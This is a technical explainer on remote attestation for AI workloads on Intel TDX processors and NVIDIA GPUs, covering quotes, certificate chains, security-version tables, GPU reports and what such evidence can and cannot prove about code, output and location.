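# Attesting AI inference across Intel and NVIDIA chips: proving which hardware ran a computation, and where

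## What has to be proved to say that a computation ran on certain chips in a certain place?

Remote attestation lets someone check a computer from a distance. A chip in the computer uses a secret key to sign a statement about what the chip is and what software it has loaded, and the person checking verifies the signature. Cloud companies offer attestation to customers who send private data to remote machines. Attestation is harder for AI because a model usually runs on both a processor, such as an Intel Xeon, and one or more NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs). Each chip's signature covers only that chip and its software, and none of the signatures shows where the machine is.

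On 31 May 2025, Tina Morrison, a former federal health regulator, gave the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* at the conference *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* (2025) in Washington, D.C. Morrison showed a record of the computing behind MindEye 2, a model that reconstructs images from brain scans. The record covered training through inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. EQTY Lab, the startup Morrison had just joined, had verified that Intel and NVIDIA chips in North Carolina did the work. Morrison didn't name the chip models, but the press release in which EQTY Lab (2024) launched its verification product five months earlier lists Intel's fifth-generation Xeons, NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs, and NVIDIA's then-upcoming Blackwell generation.

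The North Carolina sentence is short, but it bundles five claims:

1. The chips were genuine and belonged to the named families.
2. They were in a safe state, with patched firmware, debugging off and memory protection on.
3. They ran the stated code and the stated model.
4. This particular output came from them.
5. The machine stood in the named place.

Any of these can fail while the rest hold. A genuine Xeon may run firmware with a security hole that Intel fixed a year ago. A patched machine may run a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. An operator may use one properly configured server to produce evidence and send the real work to another. A server that meets all the other requirements may still be somewhere other than its claimed location. Chip signatures provide direct evidence about identity, state and loaded code. Tying an output to a machine takes further cryptography.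 Location needs separate evidence, because moving a server doesn't change its firmware hashes.

### Why two makers' chips take part

*Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the processor and the GPU share the work of running a language model. The processor receives the request and cuts the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that the model takes as input. It then groups requests to run together and launches each piece of work on the GPU, which does most of the arithmetic. The processor is needed again at least once for every token of the answer, for instance to select the token or to detect that the answer has ended. On servers with Xeons and NVIDIA H200s, in long conversations whose earlier text was already in the GPU's cache, cutting the text into tokens took up to 80 per cent of the wait for the first token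 of the answer.

In every mainstream serving system, the processor still directs each step. *Blink* (2026) proposes handing this coordination to the GPU and a programmable network card instead.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced the traffic between chips on a server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight NVIDIA B200s. The model's weights, the inputs and the selected tokens travel over PCIe, the bus that joins processor and GPU. Commands take a separate channel, and a stripped-down test model of 36 layers needed about 181 launches for each step of output. The GPUs also exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between its chips. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the host can read the data in transit. In confidential-computing mode, a GPU setting that works with protections on the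 processor, the system encrypts the traffic on all these routes.

Evidence from the GPU alone is not enough, because a program on the processor could swap the prompt before the GPU receives it, or replace the tokens that come back, without changing the GPU's signed statement. Intel (2026) does not count a GPU by itself as a complete protected environment, because the GPU depends on the processor's protected virtual machine to set up the encrypted channel and manage what goes over it.

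Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs are often paired in decentralised computing networks, where strangers rent out hardware. According to *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), most enterprise providers in these networks use Xeons with Intel's protection technology, often with NVIDIA's Hopper or Blackwell GPUs. By contrast, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack in NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* joins 72 NVIDIA GPUs to 36 NVIDIA processors, so one company vouches for both kinds of chip.

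### Hashes, signatures and nonces

A hash function turns data of any length into a short number that serves as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns "hello" into a 256-bit number that begins 2cf24dba in hexadecimal, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. When a machine loads firmware, software or settings, it records a hash of them, called a measurement. If one byte of a GPU driver changes, its measurement no longer matches the one that NVIDIA published for that version.

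The component that takes the measurements could itself be corrupt, so devices usually measure in layers. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the common architecture for attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, released it in January 2023 as an informational document, RFC 9334. It gives the example of a device with three layers: a start-up program in read-only memory, a bootloader, and an operating-system kernel. The start-up program measures the bootloader before handing over to it, and the bootloader then measures the kernel. A corrupt bootloader could report a false measurement of the kernel, but it could not erase its own measurement, which the start-up program took and protected. Nothing measures the start-up program, which is called the root of trust, so a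 checker has to rely on its maker's assurance that it is sound.

A hash proves little by itself, since anyone can look up the right value and send it, so the chip signs the hash. It signs with a private key that stays inside the chip, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data, but not who the holder is. The chip's maker therefore issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a chip it built. The key that signed the certificate usually has its own certificate from a higher key, and so on up to a root key that the maker publishes. Someone who has Intel's root key can follow these certificates down to one particular Xeon without having dealt with that Xeon before.

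The proof depends on the private key staying secret. Anyone who steals the key can sign whatever they like until checkers stop accepting its signatures. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, lists revocation, which means rejecting signatures from a compromised key, among the properties that attestation schemes must provide.

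An operator can also cheat by reusing an old signed statement, which is easier than stealing a key. For example, the operator could save a good statement on Monday, install altered software on Tuesday, and answer Tuesday's check with Monday's statement. To prevent this, the checker sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the chip includes it in the data it signs. An old statement will contain the wrong number.

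Suppose the checker sends a nonce at time n, examines the reply at time r, and accepts a maximum age of T. The test r − n < T limits the age of the reply's signature but not of its contents, because the machine may have recorded a measurement at start-up, weeks before. If the device also reports the interval g between measuring and signing, and the checker has grounds to believe it, the test becomes (r − n) + g < T. A signed timestamp would be simpler, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many protected environments have no trustworthy clock.

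### Protected environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a chip that protects code and data from the machine's operator. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a TEE to prevent outsiders from reading data in use, altering that data, or altering the code. The relevant kind for AI serving is the confidential virtual machine (VM). If a hospital processes scans on an ordinary rented VM, the cloud company's hypervisor (the program that divides one physical computer among several customers) can read every scan in the VM's memory. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts that memory with keys the hypervisor never holds. Intel's confidential VM technology is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

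The hospital also needs proof that the protection has been switched on, because it cannot see this from outside. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) states that a confidential VM without attestation does not meet the definition of confidential computing.

The same document shows that "ran the stated code" can leave a lot unproved. In the middle of its three levels of adoption, attestation covers the hardware and the VM's disk image but not the applications inside. A data centre may have many idle worker machines with identical measurements, so a match identifies the image that started up but not the model it went on to run. People may also be able to log in and change things that nothing measures. The strictest level also measures the application and removes the logins. Even then, the measurements mainly cover the launch, so attestation will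 not detect an intruder who breaks in an hour later. To assess what a claim like EQTY Lab's proves about the code, a reader therefore needs to know which files the machine measured, and when.

### Who checks what

RFC 9334 names the parties, and most of the industry now uses those names. The right-hand column of the table applies them to a server with Intel and NVIDIA chips.

| Role | What it does | On an Intel and NVIDIA server |
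|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The confidential VM on the Xeon, and each GPU |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | Intel's Trust Authority service; NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service for the GPUs |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | A server that holds the key to a model's weights; a hospital about to send a scan |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | Intel and NVIDIA, through certificates for the keys in their chips |
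| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | NVIDIA for GPU firmware and drivers; whoever built the VM image for the software in it |

One party can hold several roles. NVIDIA makes the GPU, certifies its key, publishes the expected measurements and runs a service that checks the GPU's measurements against them, so a buyer who uses that service relies on NVIDIA for all four.

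For example, a hospital might release the key to a set of scans only to an approved machine. The verifier sends the machine a nonce, and the machine passes it to its trusted hardware, which gathers the measurements and signs them together with the nonce. The machine returns the signed measurements to the verifier, which follows the certificate chain, checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with its reference values. The hospital, as the relying party, then decides whether to release the key. Birkholz and colleagues separate the verifier's judgement from the relying party's. This separation is useful because a company may want only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of a certain make. Similarly, a GPU can be genuine and fully patched but belong to someone else.

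The hospital can receive a detailed result with a separate entry for each GPU, as in a sample that Intel publishes for a server with Blackwell GPUs. Each entry records whether the certificates are still valid, the nonce matches, debugging is off and the measurements agree with NVIDIA's. It also gives the driver version and a number that identifies the individual device, but not the device's location.

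The messages can travel by two routes. In the first, which RFC 9334 compares to a passport, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and presents that result to any relying party that asks. On Google Cloud, for example, a confidential VM sends evidence to Google's verifier and presents the result to a relying party such as a key-management system. In the second, which resembles an employer's background check, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to a verifier and receives the result directly.

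A passport saves the verifier from repeating its work, and the relying party needs to understand only one format. But the passport may be out of date by the time it is presented, and if the parties use nonces, they need one when the verifier examines the evidence and another when the attester presents the result. In a background check, a single nonce can cover both steps. But a background check is less private, because the relying party handles raw evidence, which may identify the machine.

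EQTY Lab's certificates resemble passports. People normally use attestation to decide what to do next, such as whether to release a key, but the North Carolina claim was about work already finished. An auditor who opens the record a year later cannot send a nonce to the machine as it was then. The auditor has to rely on someone having requested fresh evidence at the time and preserved it in a form that nobody could alter afterwards.

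### Whom the usual threat model distrusts

In older security models for Linux, the hardware and everything beneath the kernel were trusted. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, add a new attacker, the "misbehaving host". Even if the cloud company is honest, the host's software is large and large software has flaws, so a customer is safer when fewer lines of code can do harm. A misbehaving host can start a confidential VM with altered firmware, kernel or start-up options, so these remain untrusted until attestation has confirmed them. Once the VM is running, the host can also feed it a false time or poor random numbers. Attestation detects the tampering at start-up but not the false time, so a date in a log from inside a confidential VM is only as reliable as the source of the VM's time.

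*PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting to properties of large AI models, applies this threat model to Intel and NVIDIA chips. It assumes an attacker who controls the host machine and can read or change anything outside the protected boundary. It treats Intel's processor, Intel's TDX software and the hardware of NVIDIA's H100 as trusted. It does not treat the connection between the processor and the GPU as trusted by default, and the confidential VM has to obtain attestation from the GPU before relying on the GPU. NVIDIA's threat model likewise addresses an infrastructure layer that includes the cloud provider and the host's operating system and hypervisor.

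The *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review from the research organisation MITRE, sets out the exclusions most fully. It assumes an attacker who cannot break the encryption or forge the chip makers' signatures. It excludes denial of service, because a host can always shut down a VM, and physical tampering, which it leaves to the cloud provider's physical security. The residual risks include new side channels, through which one program infers another's secrets from timing or shared caches, and ordinary bugs in the customer's own program.

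MITRE's draft also lists as an adversary a compromised or coerced verification service that passes evidence it should have rejected. This is a problem when a cloud company verifies its own machines, because customers who wanted to avoid trusting the provider still have to trust it as the verifier. Customers can avoid this by accepting only evidence that traces directly to the chip makers' keys, and by checking it themselves or through an independent party.

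These assumptions suit a customer who wants to keep secrets from the owner of a rented machine. They are less suitable for proving where a computation ran, because the owner may be the one making the claim and may have a reason to distort it, yet the assumptions include that the owner keeps the building secure.

### Promises, audits and repeat runs

Before joining EQTY Lab, Morrison worked as a regulator in a system that relied on what the talk called social trust. Companies sent in test reports as PDFs, some of them just pasted screenshots, and officials had little way to check that the tests had happened. A cloud provider's statement that a model runs on certain chips in a certain state is the same kind of evidence. It may be true, and the provider may face a penalty under its contract if it is false. Attestation moves the trust to the chip makers and the verifier, who usually have less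 to gain from lying about one customer's job.

Auditors can read source code, interview staff and inspect a building. They can also judge whether a program is any good, which a hash can't show. But their findings go stale, while a machine can produce fresh evidence within a single exchange, so audits and attestation depend on each other. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something real such as an audit. Otherwise the customer knows the fingerprint of the program the machine is running, but not what the program does. If a government compels a provider to deploy a doctored build, that build will also have a fingerprint, and the fingerprint alone won't reveal the tampering. The group suggests a single audit that all of a vendor's customers can rely on, and publishing the software alongside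 a tamper-resistant public log.

The hardware also needs outside scrutiny, because a chip's attestation cannot prove that its design is sound. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists testing laboratories, open-source review and certification among the ways to gain confidence in a TEE. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* that the technology cannot by itself secure a whole system, nor satisfy the relevant section of the French certification scheme for cloud services.

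Someone with the code, the model and the inputs can also check a result by running the job again and comparing the answers. If they agree, that is strong evidence that the first result was right, but it doesn't show which chips produced it or where they were. Repeating the computation also means doing the work twice and giving the model and the data to whoever repeats it. According to Morrison, EQTY Lab's method avoids both problems, because it verified the MindEye 2 benchmarks without reproducing the pipeline and lets an outside auditor check the record without seeing the underlying information. But a record of which code ran on which data does not show that the code was correct. If the benchmark program had scored the model wrongly, a sound attestation would have certified the wrong score, and a second run of the same program would have reproduced it.

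## How does an Intel processor prove what it is and what it is running?

Intel calls its evidence a quote. A quote describes one trust domain, which is Intel's kind of confidential VM, and the processor and Intel software underneath it. Intel (2023) specifies version 4 of the format field by field. The signed part is 632 bytes long, followed by the signatures and certificates that a verifier needs to check it.

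### How the machine makes a quote

Intel's TDX module creates and manages trust domains. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, the module runs in its own processor mode, inside an isolated range of memory. To produce quotes, it relies on two enclaves, which are small protected programs built on an older Intel technology called Software Guard Extensions (SGX). The quoting enclave signs the quotes, and the provisioning certification enclave certifies the quoting enclave's signing key.

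Enclaves can't run inside a trust domain, so the machine's owner runs them on the host or in a separate VM, and also provides the channel between them and the trust domain. An uncooperative owner can therefore block a quote, but any change to its contents will show up when someone checks it. A quote takes shape in three steps:

1. A program in the trust domain chooses 64 bytes of data, often including a verifier's nonce, and asks the TDX module for a report.
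2. The TDX module gathers the trust domain's measurements. A processor instruction adds the measurement of the module itself and seals the report with a message authentication code.
3. The trust domain passes the report to the quoting enclave, which checks the code with another processor instruction and signs the report. The signed report is the quote.

A message authentication code resembles a signature, except that the same secret key both makes it and checks it. The key stays inside the processor, and only a valid enclave on the same machine can use it to check the code. The quoting enclave can therefore use the code to confirm that the report came from its own machine, but a hospital across the country cannot check it. The quoting enclave in effect converts this local proof into one that can be checked anywhere.

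The hospital still needs a reason to trust the quoting enclave's key, because the enclave generated the key pair itself and Intel has never seen it. During set-up, the quoting enclave sends the provisioning certification enclave its public key and a sealed report containing a hash of that key. The provisioning certification enclave checks the seal, which shows that both enclaves are on the same machine, and checks that the hash matches the key. It then derives the provisioning certification key from the processor and signs the report with it.

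This derived key depends on the individual machine and on the security versions of its hardware and the enclave. A signature made with it shows that the machine has reached at least the patch level in the matching certificate. An owner who hasn't installed a fix can't hide that by presenting a certificate for the fixed version.

Intel issues the certificate after the machine registers. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide requires registration for every server with Xeon Scalable processors, even a server with only one. On first boot the firmware prepares a manifest describing the processors, with the keys they share encrypted so that Intel's registration service can read them. The service recognises genuine processors from the manifest and generates the certificate. The full chain for a Xeon server runs as follows:

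Intel's root key → Intel's platform authority → the machine's provisioning certification key → the quoting enclave's key → the quote

Intel (2020) set the root certificate to expire at the end of 2049, the platform authority's certificate to last about 15 years, and each machine's to last about seven.

### The fields, and who fills them

One signature covers the whole body of the quote, but different parties supply the values in it. The table lists the fields that matter most to a verifier.

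| Field | What it holds | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Hash of the trust domain's initial contents | The host supplies the contents; the TDX module measures them |
| RTMR0 and RTMR1 | Hashes that the virtual firmware records as it starts the system | The guest's firmware |
| RTMR2 and RTMR3 | Hashes that the operating system and applications record | The guest's operating system and programs |
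| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes for any purpose, such as a nonce or a public key | The guest |
| TDATTRIBUTES | Settings, including the debug flag | The host chooses them at creation; the TDX module records them |
| MRSEAM and TEE_TCB_SVN | Hash of the TDX module, and security versions of the module and related components | The hardware and the TDX module |
| MROWNER | An identifier for the trust domain's owner | The host, at creation |

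The TDX module computes MRTD by hashing what the host loads into a new trust domain, so the host can choose the image but not the resulting MRTD. MROWNER is also 48 bytes long and looks like a hash, but it holds whatever value the host supplied. Intel's signature shows that this value was there when the trust domain started, but whether it is true depends on the host.

The four RTMRs, or runtime measurement registers, cover what loads after the initial image. Software in the guest can add a measurement to a register but can't overwrite the register. If R is the current value and m is the new measurement, the TDX module stores

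R′ = SHA-384(R ‖ m)

where ‖ means joining the two values end to end. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. A verifier usually gets a log of the individual measurements, repeats the calculation and compares its result with the register. If malicious software deletes its own entry from the log, the totals no longer agree.

Which measurements go in which RTMR is only a convention, and the exact contents of RTMR0 and RTMR1 vary with the supplier of the virtual firmware. Phala, a cloud service that runs customers' programs in trust domains, uses RTMR0 to RTMR2 for the operating system's start-up and RTMR3 for the application. An AI model's weights are not measured in any of these registers unless a program hashes them and adds the result. The verifier has to trust that program too, because a malicious one could record the hash of an expensive model and load a cheaper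 one. A verifier should therefore check the earlier measurements, which cover the software that did the recording, before relying on RTMR3.

When the debug flag, a single bit, is set to 1, the host can read the trust domain's private memory and processor state, so encryption no longer protects them from the machine's operator. The host decides whether to create a trust domain in debug mode, but it can't hide that choice from a verifier who checks the flag. Intel advises against giving production secrets to any trust domain with the flag set.

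The first two bytes of TEE_TCB_SVN contain the TDX module's version. IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft standard for reporting the contents of quotes, puts those two bytes in a separate field and represents the debug bit as true or false. Quotes from TDX version 1.5 contain two sets of security versions, one from the trust domain's launch and one from the present. The two can differ because Intel lets an owner replace the TDX module without shutting down running trust domains.

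### The kind of processor and the individual machine

The verifier identifies the kind of processor from the machine's certificate, because none of the fields in the table gives it. The certificate accompanies the quote and contains a six-byte code called the FMSPC, which stands for family, model, stepping (a minor revision of a chip design), platform type and custom SKU (a variant made for a particular customer). Intel's documentation for its certification service uses the sample code 50806F000000.

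The code is a technical description without a product name. To support a statement such as "this ran on a fifth-generation Xeon", a verifier has to match the code to a product using information from Intel. The match is good evidence because the code comes from a certificate that Intel signed, and the operator has no control over it.

Thousands of servers can share one FMSPC, but each physical machine has its own platform identifiers. The certificate always contains a 16-byte Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), and on Xeon Scalable servers it also contains a 16-byte Platform Instance ID (PIID). Neither depends on the security version, so ordinary patching doesn't change them. Two quotes with the same PPID therefore came from the same machine, even if its firmware was updated in between.

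If the owner swaps a processor or resets the SGX settings to their factory state, the machine has to register again. After a reset, its processors also establish new shared keys. Anyone who tracks machines by platform identifier should check the identifiers again after either change.

### Checking a sample quote

Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a tutorial for cloud customers, produces a quote on a small rented trust domain. For convenience, the tutorial generates the nonce and checks the quote inside that same trust domain. A real verifier would do both on another computer, because anyone who controlled the trust domain could fake the checking program's output.

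To check the signatures, the verifier starts with Intel's root certificate, which it should already have from a source it trusts, and follows the chain down to the machine's certificate. It uses the public key in that certificate to check the signature on the quoting enclave's report, then checks that the hash in the report matches the key that signed the quote. It also compares the quoting enclave's signer, product number and settings with values that Intel publishes, because anybody can write an enclave and a genuine Xeon will run it. Once these checks pass, the verifier uses the enclave's key to check the signature on the quote.

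The root authority and the authorities beneath it each publish a signed list of certificates that Intel has revoked. The verifier checks these lists for the machine's certificate and those above it. Google's tool does this only if the user turns the option on, so it can report success without having checked for revoked certificates.

**Security version.** Intel publishes a table for each FMSPC, listing combinations of component versions from newest to oldest, with a status for each. The machine's certificate supplies 16 version numbers c₁ to c₁₆ for the hardware and firmware, and a number p for the provisioning certification enclave. The quote supplies another 16, t₀ to t₁₅, for the TDX components. If capital letters stand for the numbers in one row of the table, the machine matches that row when

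cᵢ ≥ Cᵢ for every i,  p ≥ P,  and tⱼ ≥ Tⱼ for every j.

The verifier takes the status of the first matching row. A single component that is too old moves the whole machine down to an older row. For newer TDX modules (t₁ ≥ 1), the verifier leaves t₀ and t₁ out of this comparison and looks up the module in a separate table.

Intel's sample table for 50806F000000 has two rows. The newer row, dated 10 November 2021, requires p to be at least 11 and has the status UpToDate. The older row, dated 4 January 2018, requires p to be at least 5 and has the status OutOfDate. The other numbers are the same in both rows. A machine that has p = 9 and meets the other requirements fails the newer row but matches the older one, so it is out of date. A machine with p = 4 matches neither row, and Intel's rules treat its version as unsupported.

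The verifier compares REPORTDATA with the nonce, the random number it sent. Google's tutorial fills all 64 bytes of REPORTDATA with the nonce. A guest that also includes a public key or a hash of other evidence has to fit everything into the same 64 bytes, typically by hashing it all together.

**Measurements.** Google publishes signed lists of the MRTD values for its official virtual firmware. The tutorial's second tool reads the MRTD from the quote, downloads the matching list, checks Google's signature on it and compares the values. A match shows that the trust domain started with genuine Google firmware, but not which operating system or model the firmware then loaded. To check those, a customer also has to compare the RTMRs with reference values.

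Much of this work falls to the verifier. Intel's verification library checks the signatures, the revocation lists and the security version, but whoever calls the library must check the contents of the quote's body. A quote can pass every check in the library even if it comes from a trust domain in debug mode, running unknown software, and contains last month's nonce. Knowing that a quote was verified therefore means little without knowing what the verifier compared and with which values.

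### What "up to date" means

Intel defines UpToDate to mean that a machine has the fixes that attestation currently enforces. A machine with this status can still have a known security hole, because Intel may publish a warning about a flaw some time before attestation begins to enforce the fix.

When Intel discloses a flaw that affects SGX or TDX, it starts a "TCB recovery" and offers two versions of the table. (TCB stands for trusted computing base, the components on which security depends.) The "early" version usually enforces the fix from the day of disclosure, and the "standard" version usually starts 12 months later. Verifiers get the standard version by default, so an unpatched server can count as up to date almost a year after its flaw became public.

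The delay gives cloud companies time to patch large fleets. Without it, healthy services would fail on the day of every disclosure. But attackers can also read Intel's advisories, so the early table gives much stronger evidence for a record meant to convince outsiders, like EQTY Lab's. The record should state which table the verifier used.

A verifier can also request a particular table by number. Suppose Intel discloses one flaw in January and another in July. In September, the early table requires both fixes and the standard table requires neither. To require the January fix while allowing more time for July's, the verifier has to request the January table by number. Intel describes this option for this situation.

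Several results fall between a clean pass and a failure:

- *Configuration needed* means that the machine has the latest patches but a hardware setting may leave it exposed.
- *Software hardening needed* means that only the software inside the trust domain can close the hole. The verifier has to work out from the measurements whether that software does so.
- *Relaunch advised* means that the owner updated the TDX module while the trust domain was running. The trust domain now has the fixed module but started under the vulnerable one, so somebody may already have stolen its secrets. The relying party has to decide whether to replace them.

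Attestation fails if a signature is invalid or a key has been revoked, and Intel tells verifiers not to apply a more lenient policy. Verifiers have some latitude with an out-of-date machine. Each row in the table has a date, and a machine that matches the row has the fixes for all relevant advisories up to that date. A bank might accept machines that are at most 30 days behind, for example, or insist on the fix for one especially serious flaw. The dates are more reliable than the list of advisories that the library also returns. Intel acknowledged during its twentieth recovery that this list could omit flaws in the TDX module, though the status and date remained accurate.

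### After Intel publishes a fix

The machine's owner has to install the fix, but that alone may not change the machine's status. If the fix affects platform firmware other than the TDX module, the machine also has to register again. The security check takes most of its numbers from the certificate, so a patched server that still presents its old certificate will look unpatched, which is a safer error than an unpatched server looking patched.

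The verifier also has to update its copy of Intel's tables and revocation lists, which currently expire after 30 days. An operator with an unpatched machine benefits if the verifier keeps using an old table that still counts the machine as up to date. Intel's library reports expired data in a separate output, not as an error, so a program that checks only for errors can miss it. The library also relies on the caller to supply the correct date. A verifier without a reliable clock can instead require a minimum table number, since the numbers only go up.

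After a processor's regular servicing period ends, Intel may offer further updates for a fee. Once all servicing ends, Intel stops assessing the processor for new flaws, and the processor cannot get a positive status under the newest table, however well its owner has maintained it. An old quote can still show what a machine's status was at the time, provided someone also saved the tables that the verifier used.

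### The GPU, the output and the place

Suppose a quote passes every check: the certificate belongs to a recent Xeon, the early table lists the processor as up to date, debugging is off, and all the measurements match. The verifier then has strong evidence about the processor and the software in the trust domain, under a threat model that excludes physical attacks.

The quote has no field for a GPU. If the measured software includes NVIDIA's driver, the quote shows that the trust domain was ready to use an NVIDIA GPU, but not that a genuine one was attached. The guest can put a hash of the GPU's evidence in REPORTDATA, but someone still has to check that evidence against NVIDIA's keys, because Intel's signature doesn't make it valid. Intel explains how to attest attached devices in separate documents.

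The quote doesn't contain prompts or answers. The report records the trust domain's measurements when the guest asks for the report, and a server may then answer thousands of requests. To show that an answer wasn't computed on another machine, the guest has to link the answer to the quote cryptographically. For example, it can put a public key in REPORTDATA and later sign its answers with the matching private key.

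The address in every machine's certificate is Intel's, in Santa Clara, California, so it does not show where the machine is. The quoting enclave can attach extra data for the provisioning certification key to sign, and Intel mentions geography as one possible use. But an enclave cannot detect its own location, so somebody would have to supply it. MROWNER has the same weakness when a cloud company uses it, as Google does, for a hash that covers the VM's zone. The platform identifier shows which machine made the quote, and a separate record could connect that machine to a building. However, moving a server does not require a new registration, so a Xeon moved to another state would keep its certificate and its PPID.

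## How does an NVIDIA GPU prove what it is and what state it is in?

An NVIDIA GPU signs an attestation report, its counterpart to Intel's quote. The report contains the verifier's nonce and 64 records of the GPU's firmware and settings, and five certificates connect its signature to NVIDIA. Intel documents its quote field by field, but NVIDIA has published far less about how its GPUs work internally. The most detailed public account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They reconstructed the design by observing an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, as it started up and ran.

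### Two keys and a secure start

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different secret key into fuses in each GPU, and nobody can rewrite it later. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host never have access to the key.

This device identity key certifies a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. The GPU derives the attestation key while starting up, by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware. If s is the secret, m the firmware's measurement and f a one-way function, the key is

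k = f(s, m)

Altering the firmware changes m and therefore k, and nobody can calculate k from m without s. Tying k to the firmware limits the damage from a stolen key. If an attacker exploits a flaw in old firmware to extract k, they can't use it to pass the GPU off as a patched one, because the certificate for k contains an identifier for the old firmware and verifiers compare that identifier with the report.

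Measuring firmware only records what loads. NVIDIA's GPUs also use secure boot, which refuses to run firmware that lacks a valid NVIDIA signature. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, add that the hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset. The H100 has several small processors for security and management, which start in a fixed order:

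1. Some boards have a separate Microchip controller, which starts first and checks the firmware of the GPU's foundation security processor. Read-only code inside the GPU checks the same firmware again.
2. NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the server's main processor, places two more pieces of firmware in ordinary memory, where the host can alter them. The foundation security processor copies the first piece and checks its signature.
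3. The first piece copies the second into the GPU's memory, checks it, and starts it on the GPU system processor, which manages the GPU's resources.
4. The GPU system processor starts SEC2, a processor that decrypts incoming data and erases memory after use.

In step 2, the GPU copies the firmware before checking it. If the GPU checked the firmware in place, the host could swap it after the check.

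### Certificates and revocation

The chain of certificates runs as follows:

NVIDIA's root key → the GPU model's key → the provisioner's key → the individual GPU's identity key → its attestation key → the report

The GPU supplies the certificates for its own two keys, and the driver supplies the other three. A compromised driver could build a false chain on a false root certificate, so the verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy. It then checks each signature in the chain.

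The verifier also asks NVIDIA's online status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. The service answers queries about individual certificates, whereas Intel publishes signed revocation lists that a verifier can download and keep. Each answer has its own signature and nonce, so an attacker can't hide a revocation by replaying an earlier "good" response.

Revocation is especially important for GPUs because their certificates practically never expire. In Intel's published sample result for a server with GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, whereas an Intel server's certificate lasts about seven years.

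### What the report measures

*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange for an NVIDIA H200 combined with Intel's TDX. The verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a report that contains the nonce and is signed with the attestation key. Each of the report's 64 records contains a hash, its size and the measurement format. A separate block lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the GPU's board).

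NVIDIA measures firmware and selected settings that matter for security. Hashing everything in the GPU would be impractical, because the GPU holds a vast amount of data and much of it changes as the GPU works. A match is therefore good evidence about the measured items, but it doesn't cover the rest of the GPU.

The verifier uses the two version numbers to download two files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. NVIDIA calls these files reference integrity manifests and signs them with a separate certificate chain, which the verifier also checks against its own copy of the root. The verifier then confirms that the two files don't both set a value for the same record, combines them, and compares every measurement with the permitted values, rejecting the GPU if any measurement doesn't match.

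NVIDIA also issues reference files for pre-release drivers and marks their certificates as "on hold". Its verification service used to accept these certificates, but according to NVIDIA's *Releases*, a log of changes to the service, it has rejected them since 5 December 2024 unless the client asks to allow them. A pass from before that date may therefore be for a pre-release driver.

It is also hard to tell what the "driver" measurements cover. The driver runs on the processor, inside the confidential VM, but each release also includes firmware for the GPU. A developer who had worked through the whole procedure asked about this in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which defines each field of the result, mentions only "runtime measurements". A cautious verifier would treat the GPU's report as evidence about the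 GPU's firmware and rely on the Intel measurements for the driver code in the VM.

### The encrypted session between driver and GPU

The GPU and the driver communicate over PCIe, which the host can read. They set up an encrypted session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets devices identify themselves and agree on keys. The driver opens the session, and the GPU system processor responds.

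First they need a shared secret, even though the host sees every message between them. They create it with a Diffie–Hellman exchange. In a toy version with the public numbers 23 and 5, the driver picks the secret number 6 and sends 5⁶ mod 23 = 8, where "mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23. The GPU picks 15 and sends 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

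19⁶ mod 23 = 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

Both now have the shared secret 2, but the host has seen only 8 and 19. Real exchanges use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work backwards to either side's secret. But the exchange alone doesn't show who is at the other end. A host could pose as the GPU to the driver and as the driver to the GPU, so the GPU also has to prove its identity with its certificates.

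From the shared secret, the driver and the GPU derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. On the H100, Gu and colleagues counted 44:

- Six protect commands, memory transfers and error messages between the driver and the GPU system processor.
- Six protect traffic to SEC2.
- The other 32 protect bulk data. The H100 has eight copy engines, which move data in and out, and each has separate keys for the two directions and for ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel (8 × 2 × 2).

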